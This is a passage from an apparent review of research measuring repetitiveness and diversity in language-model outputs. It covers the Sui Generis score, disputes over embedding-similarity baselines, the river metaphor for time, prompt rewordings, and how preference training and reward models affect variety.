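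GPT-5 did have to find the Structure passages, and it found almost none of them. In the news articles, it highlighted 3% of the characters that editors had marked, and the editors had marked 25% of what it highlighted. Shaib and colleagues are more positive about its ability to tell which articles contain faults. With a separate prompt for each code, GPT-5 highlighted something in 80% of articles, and the editors did so in 82%. Its precision was 0.81 and its recall was 0.83. But a program that picked 80% of the articles at random would have had a precision of about 0.82 and a recall of 0.80, so these figures aren't evidence of agreement.

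### Plots that recur in other samples

In Franz Kafka's very short story *Give It Up*, a man asks a policeman the way to the station, and the policeman tells him to give up and turns away. For *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the first part of the story and sampled 100 continuations. None resembled Kafka's ending. In 50 of them the policeman tells the man to take the second left, in 18 he tells him to take the second right, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark. Any one of these would be a sensible, if tame, ending on its own.

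Their Sui Generis score measures how rarely each part of a story recurs in such alternatives. The software divides the story into segments of 30 or 50 words. After each segment, it stops and has a language model write 20 new continuations from that point. GPT-4 then checks whether each continuation contains a plot element similar to a later segment of the original, ignoring details such as names. If pᵢⱼ is the share of continuations written after segment j that contain something like segment i, the score for segment i is

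SGᵢ = Σⱼ 0.9ʲ × (−ln pᵢⱼ) / Σⱼ 0.9ʲ, for all j < i

The weights 0.9ʲ count a recurrence more when the model had read less of the story. A low score means that the plot element is common. Suppose that in the third segment of a lighthouse story, the keeper gets a letter from his drowned brother. If such a letter appears in 5 of 20 continuations written after the first segment and in 10 of 20 written after the second, the score is 1.06.

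A story's score therefore depends on what else the model writes from the same beginnings, and it would change with a different model or more samples. Scoring a 500-word story takes 910 calls to a language model, which Xu and colleagues priced at about $7.

The score depends heavily on the number of samples. An element that appears in 3% of continuations has a 54% chance of being absent from a batch of 20, which would make it look unique, but only a 5% chance of being absent from a batch of 100. The formula is undefined when p is zero, but several segments in a published example score 13.82, which is −ln(0.000001), so the software apparently replaces zero with one in a million. One recurrence in 20 scores 3.00 and 20 in 20 scores 0, so the first recurrence lowers the score far more than the next 19 combined.

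Xu and colleagues saw this effect in a story that GPT-4 built by choosing the most unusual of 100 alternatives at each step. The story scored as high as human writing with 20 continuations per segment, but when they used 100, it scored 6.4 points below a human story on the same prompt.

Across 100 stories and plot summaries, human writing scored much higher than text by GPT-4 or LLaMA-3. Part of this gap is automatic, because a model's story is more likely to resemble that model's other continuations than a story from elsewhere is. But LLaMA-3's stories scored only 0.6 to 1.6 points higher when GPT-4 wrote the continuations, while the gap between LLaMA-3 and people was more than 6 points. So the two models seem to share plot elements that people seldom use.

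Four people read nine of LLaMA-3's stories one segment at a time and rated how surprising each of the 159 segments was, given the story so far, from 1 to 3. The correlation between their average rating and the Sui Generis score was 0.55. Readers therefore tend to expect what the model often writes.

These readers saw only one version of each story, so they could not have noticed that its plot elements recur in other versions. Their ratings measure how predictable a story is, which is related to sameness but distinct from it. If the correlation had been near 1, the score would have been pointless, because a reader's reaction to one version would have given the same information as the extra samples. The most interesting segments surprise a first-time reader even though the model writes them constantly, and each one lowers the correlation.

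A smaller test directly measured whether people see the same repetitions. Four judges read 20 pairs of plot segments and said whether the same element appeared in both, with "partially" as a third option. GPT-4's answers correlated with the judges' average at 0.85. The correlation was 0.50 for embedding similarity, 0.46 for ROUGE-L homogenization, 0.33 for Self-BLEU, 0.23 for n-gram diversity and 0.07 for the compression ratio. These figures are rough because there were only 20 pairs. The 95% interval is about 0.65 to 0.94 for GPT-4 and about 0.07 to 0.77 for embeddings. The small sample also puts the compression ratio at a disadvantage, since it works best on large collections. Still, the results support Xu and colleagues' decision to use a language model to compare plots.

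### How far readers agree

These studies report agreement in different ways, and some, such as Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, give no agreement figure for diversity ratings, which matter most here. The table includes Zhang, Peng and Bollegala's comparison of commonsense sets, which provides the best available agreement figure for judgments of variety.

| Raters' task | Study | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
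| Choose the more varied of two sets | Zhang, Peng and Bollegala | 5 | kappa 0.45 |
| Say whether a plot element recurs in another text | Xu and colleagues | 4 | kappa 0.33 |
| Rate how surprising a segment is | Xu and colleagues | 4 | alpha 0.68 |
| Mark structural faults in one text | Shaib and colleagues | 3 | kappa 0.13 |
| Say whether one text is slop | Shaib and colleagues | 3 | kappa −0.12 to 0.11 |

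The 0.68 for surprise is probably too high to compare with the rest. Xu and colleagues call it Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between individual raters. But each rater's scores correlated only 0.38 to 0.49 with the average of the other three. That implies a correlation of about 0.3 between any two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha should then be about 0.3 too. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how reliable the average of all four raters is, would be roughly 0.65, so the paper may have reported Cronbach's alpha as Krippendorff's.

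With that correction, people agree moderately when they compare two sets, less when they compare plot elements or rate surprise, and hardly at all when they judge whether one text is repetitive or sloppy. A plausible reason is that raters who see two sets side by side all make the same comparison, while a rater with one text has to judge it against a standard from memory. But the tasks differ in other ways. The commonsense sets contained four short sentences each, while the news articles averaged 871 words and the editors could apply several codes to any passage. A fair test would have the same people judge the same texts, first one at a time and then in sets.

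### Readers who remember earlier outputs

None of these studies asked readers whether an output repeated something they had read before. NoveltyBench came close, since its annotators judged whether someone who had seen one response would benefit from seeing another. But both responses answered the same prompt, and the annotators could compare them directly. Someone who uses a model for many different tasks would have to remember what it wrote days earlier to notice the repetition.

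Xu and colleagues suggest that familiarity explains why studies disagree about whether language models are creative. A story may seem original to someone who has read little by the model and banal to someone who has read a lot. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the surprise ratings don't test it, because the study didn't compare readers who knew the model's stories well with readers who didn't.

Some of the raters may already have read enough model output to notice repetition. Each copy-editor in the slop study read 71 news articles, many of them written by just three models. If the same three people rated every set in the short-story study, each of them read 450 stories. By the end they might well have noticed a name or type of ending that kept recurring, but their task was to rate each set separately.

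A direct test would need two groups of readers. One would read twenty responses by a single model to unrelated prompts, and the other would read twenty by different human writers. Both would then read the same new response from that model and say how familiar it seemed. Since the final text is identical, any difference between the groups would come from their earlier reading. Repeating the test with several models would show whether familiarity correlates with the self-repetition score, the template rate or neither.

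## Measurements of current models and the dispute over baselines

Much of the current argument about sameness in chatbots goes back to a survey by Jiang and colleagues, who compared embeddings of responses from dozens of models and concluded that each model repeats itself and that different models converge on similar answers. In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the data and argued that much of this similarity comes from the shared prompt. The two groups largely agree on the numbers but disagree about what to compare them with. Neither group asked readers how repetitive the responses were, so the argument depends heavily on what embeddings measure.

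### Similarity within and between models

Jiang and colleagues started with 37,426 short English queries from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o classified 26,070 of them as open-ended. Three raters checked each query in a sample of 100 of these, and the majority agreed with the classification for 89. The similarity measurements use 100 prompts, and the main text covers 25 of the more than 70 models tested.

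For each model and prompt, the researchers averaged the cosine similarity between pairs of the model's 50 responses. The average exceeded 0.8 for 79% of model-prompt combinations. Results for some individual models, mostly from 2024, are below.

| Model | Prompts averaging above 0.9 | Prompts averaging 0.8 to 0.9 | Mean over all 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61 | 22 | 0.89 |
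| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 51 | 36 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51 | 30 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42 | 39 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 52 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 34 | 0.75 |

The smallest model has the lowest similarity, but this isn't necessarily a strength, because in NoveltyBench it gave many distinct but poor answers. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured diversity but not quality.

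Responses from different models were only slightly less alike. Among the 25 models, the average similarity between two models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. GPT-4o averaged 0.81 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.75 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The survey also measured how far the models' responses intermingle. For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues pooled all 1,250 responses, found the 50 most similar to one another, and counted the models that wrote them. If each model gave its own distinct kind of answer, all 50 would come from one model. The average was about eight models, which they take as a sign that models often produce highly similar content.

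Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the count also needs an upper reference point. A random draw of 50 from the 1,250 responses would miss any given model about 12.5% of the time, so it would include 25 × 0.875, or about 21.9, models on average. Eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing. Neither extreme is realistic for 25 writers answering the same question, so it's hard to say whether eight is a lot. The count also covers only the most similar 4% of responses to each prompt.

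### How similar different ideas are

Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between responses to different prompts, which was usually between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this comparison and got a median of 0.11, with about one pair in 2,000 above 0.8. A pair of responses to different prompts might consist of a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen. Almost any two relevant answers to the same prompt would be more alike than that, whether people or models wrote them.

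Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked for a more demanding baseline in pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas. For example, one response might compare time to a river and the other to a thief. Schaeffer's team used responses from 43 open-weight models, which the original researchers had shared, and identified different ideas in two ways.

The first way was to cluster the embeddings of the responses to each of 50 prompts and keep only pairs from different clusters. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense regions without being told how many to find. On 34 prompts it produced too few clusters or too many, or left out more than half of the responses, so the researchers switched to another algorithm that always makes five. The median similarity between clusters was 0.723, and it stayed between 0.715 and 0.728 when they made three or eight clusters instead.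 A drawback is that the same embeddings are used both to define the ideas and to measure the distance between them.

The second way avoids this circularity. Claude Fable 5, which was not one of the 43 models, read 100 responses to each of 15 prompts and assigned each response to one core idea, using only the text. The median similarity between responses with different ideas was 0.703.

| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
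|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labelled ideas | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, all pairs (original survey) | not given | 81% | 61.2% |

The bottom row shows min-p sampling, and the figures for ordinary sampling are at least as high. By this comparison, the original survey's pairs exceed 0.8 between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas (61.2/32 and 61.2/20). Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this excess is real, but say the weaker baseline made it look much larger.

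The excess is still large enough to imply a lot of repetition. Suppose a share f of all pairs express the same idea, and every one of those pairs exceeds 0.8. The remaining pairs exceed it 20% of the time, so

f + (1 − f) × 0.20 = 0.612

which gives f = 0.52. If some same-idea pairs fall below 0.8, f must be higher. With the clustering baseline, the same calculation gives at least 0.43. So roughly half of all pairs, or more, would share an idea. This is only a rough estimate, because the two kinds of pair may not be fully comparable. In particular, responses from one model may share a style that makes even different ideas look alike, while the baseline comes from a pool of many models.

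The baseline is a bigger problem for the claim about different models. The lowest average similarity between two models is 0.71, about the same as the median for a pair with different ideas. The highest, 0.82 between DeepSeek-V3 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, is well above that median. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet average 0.75, which is too close to the baseline to be good evidence that they had the same ideas.

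The baseline also varies widely between prompts. With the clustering method, the typical similarity between different ideas was 0.26 for one prompt and 0.90 for another, and it exceeded 0.8 for 11 of the 50 prompts. A fixed threshold of 0.8 is therefore too lenient for some prompts and too strict for others. Even within a prompt, similarity only modestly predicts whether two responses share an idea. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared a same-idea pair with a different-idea pair, as labeled by Claude Fable 5, the same-idea pair had the higher cosine similarity about 73% of the time.

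Both methods also depend on how finely they divide ideas. If the labels treat "a keeper finds a letter" and "a keeper finds a message in a bottle" as different ideas, near-paraphrases enter the baseline and raise it.

### The river of time

For the metaphors about time, Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled what each response compares time to, both in their own 750 responses from 15 models and in the 2,150 responses from the 43 models in the original data.

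| Responses that contain the metaphor | 15 models, 2026 reanalysis | 43 models, original data |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |

The first column adds up to more than 100% because some responses offer several metaphors. In the newer pool, 132 responses gave the user a list to choose from, and 26 of the 37 metaphors occur only in such lists. In the original data, QwQ-32B-Preview, which writes long brainstorming lists, supplied over a third of the metaphors counted. Leaving it out reduces the effective number from 7.11 to 2.05.

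Claude Fable 5 did almost all the labelling. A separate copy, given only the text, relabelled 100 random responses from each pool. The two sets of labels matched on whether a river was present for all 100 responses from one pool and 98 from the other. Two copies of one model might make the same errors, but few readers would disagree about whether a sentence compares time to a river.

These labels contradict the description of two clusters, since weaving is a small minority in both pools. But they don't make the models look more varied, because a set in which nine in ten responses contain the same metaphor is arguably more repetitive than one with two large groups. Schaeffer and colleagues say they aren't claiming the responses are diverse.

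They have better evidence for their claim that time is an extreme example. They collected metaphors on twelve topics, and those about time had the highest average similarity within a model, 0.854, while those about food had the lowest, 0.741. When Claude Fable 5 labelled the core ideas, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the responses about time but only 23% of those about nature. The effective number of ideas was 1.63 for time and 4.90 for nature. The effective numbers exclude any idea with fewer than ten of the 100 labelled responses, so they can't exceed ten and probably understate the variety.

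### Newer models and reworded prompts

Most of the 15 models in the reanalysis, which include Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are newer than those in the original survey. Their average similarity within a model, 0.805, is consistent with the original finding, so this measure shows no sign that newer models have solved the problem. However, the replication covers only metaphors, and its OpenAI models are all versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so it provides little evidence about OpenAI's later models.

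Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether a different prompt would help. They compared the plain prompt, "Write a metaphor about" a topic, with five alternatives. These told the model to write a creative metaphor, write an original one without clichés, draw inspiration from an unexpected field, write as a poet known for startling images, or work out what most language models would say and do something else. The researchers collected 50 responses from each of the 15 models for every combination of topic and prompt.

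The poet prompt had the largest effect on most measures:

| Measure, averaged over twelve topics | Plain prompt | Poet prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank within a model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Effective rank, all models pooled | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Rao's Q, all models pooled | 0.341 | 0.443 |
| Share of the most common idea | 48% | 34% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 |

Length doesn't explain the gains, since responses to the poet prompt were about 26% shorter. But the evidence for new ideas is much weaker than the evidence for more varied embeddings. The increase in the effective number of ideas could easily be due to chance. The share of the most common idea did fall, but the table includes only responses that fit one of the common ideas. Under the rewordings tested, 39% to 45% of responses fit none of those ideas, compared with 20% for the plain prompt. These responses could be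 new ideas that occur only a few times each, or odd responses that are hard to classify, and the method can't distinguish the two.

The rise in effective rank is also easy to overinterpret. Schaeffer and colleagues subtract the average embedding before they calculate it, so it describes the directions in which responses scatter around their centre and does not measure how tightly they cluster. Within a single model, responses about time have the second-highest effective rank of the twelve topics, even though they are the most alike by cosine similarity. Small differences around one idea can produce a high effective rank, as the mild rephrasings did in the earlier example.

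The rewordings also did little to make the models differ from one another. Only one of the five prompts raised Rao's Q for the models' average responses, by 4%. The poet prompt seems to have moved all the models' responses in roughly the same direction, so someone who switched models would still get much the same answers.

This experiment bears on Jiang and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from their min-p results, that the solution must come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method isn't evidence about prompts, which a chatbot's provider could reword without involving the user. They add that the original survey never tested a change in training. Both objections seem right, but they don't show that training is the wrong place to intervene. Li and colleagues' diversity-weighted training raised both the number of distinct answers and the win rate,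 whereas nobody has checked whether the poet prompt makes the metaphors worse.

### The missing human answers

Neither study includes human answers to the same prompts. The river is an old and common metaphor for time among people too. If 80 out of 100 people asked for a metaphor about time chose the river, models that choose it 80% of the time would be reproducing a human habit. If only 30 did, the models would be much narrower than people. The responses in the survey are compatible with either case.

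Even identical responses can be misleading evidence of lost creativity. Most people, for example, will complete the phrase "as busy as a" with "bee". An exact match between two models is only surprising if people's answers to that prompt rarely match.

Jiang and colleagues have indirect evidence on this point. They asked people how many reasonable answers each prompt allows, and split the prompts into a more open and a less open group. If similarity only reflected a shortage of possible answers, it should be much lower for the more open group. Across 42 models, it was 0.800 for the more open group and 0.837 for the less open group. The small gap suggests that models vary their answers less than the prompts allow.

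The grouping is crude, though. A prompt counted as more open if any of its three raters thought it allowed more than 20 answers. About 35% of individual ratings were that high, so if raters judged independently, about 72% of prompts would be in the more open group. Many would be there because of only one high rating, which would shrink any difference between the groups.

A real human baseline is harder to collect than it used to be. Researchers usually recruit people online and pay them per task, and these workers can now get their answers from a chatbot. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three prompts, suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, and didn't use them. They recommend attention checks and some way to verify who wrote each answer. Supervised writing in a classroom or laboratory would be more secure, but slow and expensive for 100 prompts.

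Texts written before chatbots would avoid the problem. WritingPrompts, a collection of story prompts and replies from Reddit, dates from 2018, but it has its own biases. People who post there choose their prompts. They can also read earlier replies, so they may avoid ideas that others have used. The stories may also be in the models' training data.

Researchers also have to decide which people to compare with a model. Fifty people who each write one metaphor will probably produce a more varied set than one person who writes fifty, which was already a problem with NoveltyBench's human comparison. Jiang and colleagues mainly worry that models will narrow human culture as more people rely on them. The fifty people are the right comparison for that concern, because they are the writers the model would replace.

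In the survey's latest version, dated 6 October 2026, Jiang and colleagues say that the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify creative expression, and that text embeddings may not capture the full range of creative variation. They describe some convergence among models as statistically expected and say they haven't established what causes it. None of these passages mentions the reanalysis, so they may not be a response to it. The list of limitations doesn't include the lack of human answers.

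### Does preference training reduce variety?

One suspected cause of sameness is preference training, which trains a model to produce responses that people prefer or that reward models score highly. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Two common methods are PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and DPO, which trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

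Kirk and colleagues compared summarisation models after supervised fine-tuning and after PPO, and found that the PPO models' summaries were less varied in both wording and embeddings. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) reported an apparently opposite result in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. When they counted only responses of adequate quality, preference-trained models produced more variety than models with only supervised fine-tuning or neither kind of training.

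Their main test uses computer programs, because software can check both quality and meaning. They rewrote 108 competitive programming problems so that each prompt describes only the input, such as a list of groups of four numbers, and leaves the model to decide what to do with it. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two programs have the same meaning if they return the same outputs on all the tests. The score is

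effective semantic diversity = number of different valid programs / number of all programs

An invented example shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose a raw model and a preference-trained model each write 20 programs.

| | Raw model | Preference-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs | 4 | 16 |
| Different valid programs | 4 | 8 |
| Different programs as a share of valid ones | 100% | 50% |
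| Effective semantic diversity | 20% | 40% |

A preference-trained model can repeat itself more among its valid programs and still give the user twice as many different programs, because it produces valid ones much more often. Shypula and colleagues found that valid programs from preference-trained models were less diverse in meaning, but that the larger number of valid programs outweighed this loss.

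A measure without a quality filter unfairly favors the raw model, because broken outputs can differ from one another in any number of ways. In one comparison of three Llama 3.1 models, the raw model looked the most diverse by embedding distance, although very few of its programs were valid.

Preference training, especially reinforcement learning, was associated with less variety in the wording and structure of programs, but with more varied wording in creative writing. The creative writing result fits the results of Karouzos and colleagues for open-ended tasks. The association between preference training and variety therefore depends on the task as well as on the measure.

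Shypula and colleagues also use a pairwise version of the score, because the simple count becomes misleading when sets contain different numbers of valid programs. At least as they define it, the pairwise version has a flaw that the simple count doesn't. It treats two invalid programs as the same, but a valid and an invalid program as different. Ten copies of one valid program plus ten crashes therefore score 100/190, or 0.53, the same as ten copies each of two valid programs, even though the second set contains twice as many useful programs.

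For stories, there is no test of whether the text works, so GPT-4.1 mini rates both the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair. The distance between two stories is

d = quality of first × quality of second × (1 − similarity)

with everything on a scale from 0 to 1. Quality enters twice, so it has a strong influence. If all stories have a quality of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.4, the score is 0.15. Raise the quality to 0.8 and the similarity to 0.7, and the score goes up to 0.19, although the stories are now much more alike. Whether preference training appears to help therefore depends on how the judge's ratings convert to that scale. A judge that is itself a chat assistant may also favour the style of other chat assistants.

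The two findings are compatible because they address different questions. Someone who generates thousands of programs and discards the broken ones should care about how many different programs are left. When a user asks a modern chatbot for a story, the response is nearly always acceptable, so filtering out bad responses removes little, and any remaining sameness is among good ones. Shypula and colleagues also find a loss of diversity among good responses, at least for programs.

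The same reasoning suggests that preference training has diminishing benefits. Once 95% of responses are valid, further training can raise that share by at most 5 percentage points, but it can still remove a lot of variety. The experiment by Li and colleagues is consistent with this, since models that were already chat assistants gave fewer distinct answers after ordinary reinforcement learning.

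Larger models may have higher effective semantic diversity, but Shypula and colleagues found that small models, down to about 500 million parameters, were often the most efficient for their size at generating different valid programs. Nonsense may therefore not fully explain the low similarity of small models in the survey, though programs and open-ended chat could well differ in this respect.

### Reward models and equally good answers

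If preference training narrows the range of good responses, reward models may be partly responsible. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to 50 prompts. They compared the average ratings with scores from six reward models and from language models acting as judges. The scores correlated less with the human ratings among responses that people had rated about equally good.

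Their explanation is that a reward model often scores one answer higher than others that people like equally. Training then makes the higher-scoring answer more common, as in the earlier example where the letter sentence narrowly outscored the alternatives. This mechanism is plausible, but a falling correlation is weak evidence for it, because correlations tend to fall whenever the range of the data narrows.

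Suppose a reward model scored every response at its true quality. An average of 25 ratings would still contain some error, perhaps with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.6, the model's correlation with the average rating is 0.95. Among similar responses, where true quality might have a standard deviation of only 0.2, the correlation drops to 0.71, even though the model's scores are still correct. A more direct test would be to take pairs of responses that people rate equally and measure how far apart the reward model scores them.

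### Repetition across different prompts

Nearly all of these results concern responses to the same prompt. In the reanalysis, Schaeffer and colleagues also made one small comparison of responses to different prompts. The median similarity was 0.111 for pairs from the same model and 0.109 for pairs from different models. By this measure, responses to different prompts are barely more similar when they come from the same model than when they come from different models.

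Models may still have habits that embeddings miss. Embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about, so if a cover letter and a birthday toast began with the same five words, or ended with the same kind of reassurance, their embeddings would probably hardly change. An n-gram or template count would be more likely to detect such a habit, if researchers ran it on texts of equal length and compared the result with human answers to the same prompts.
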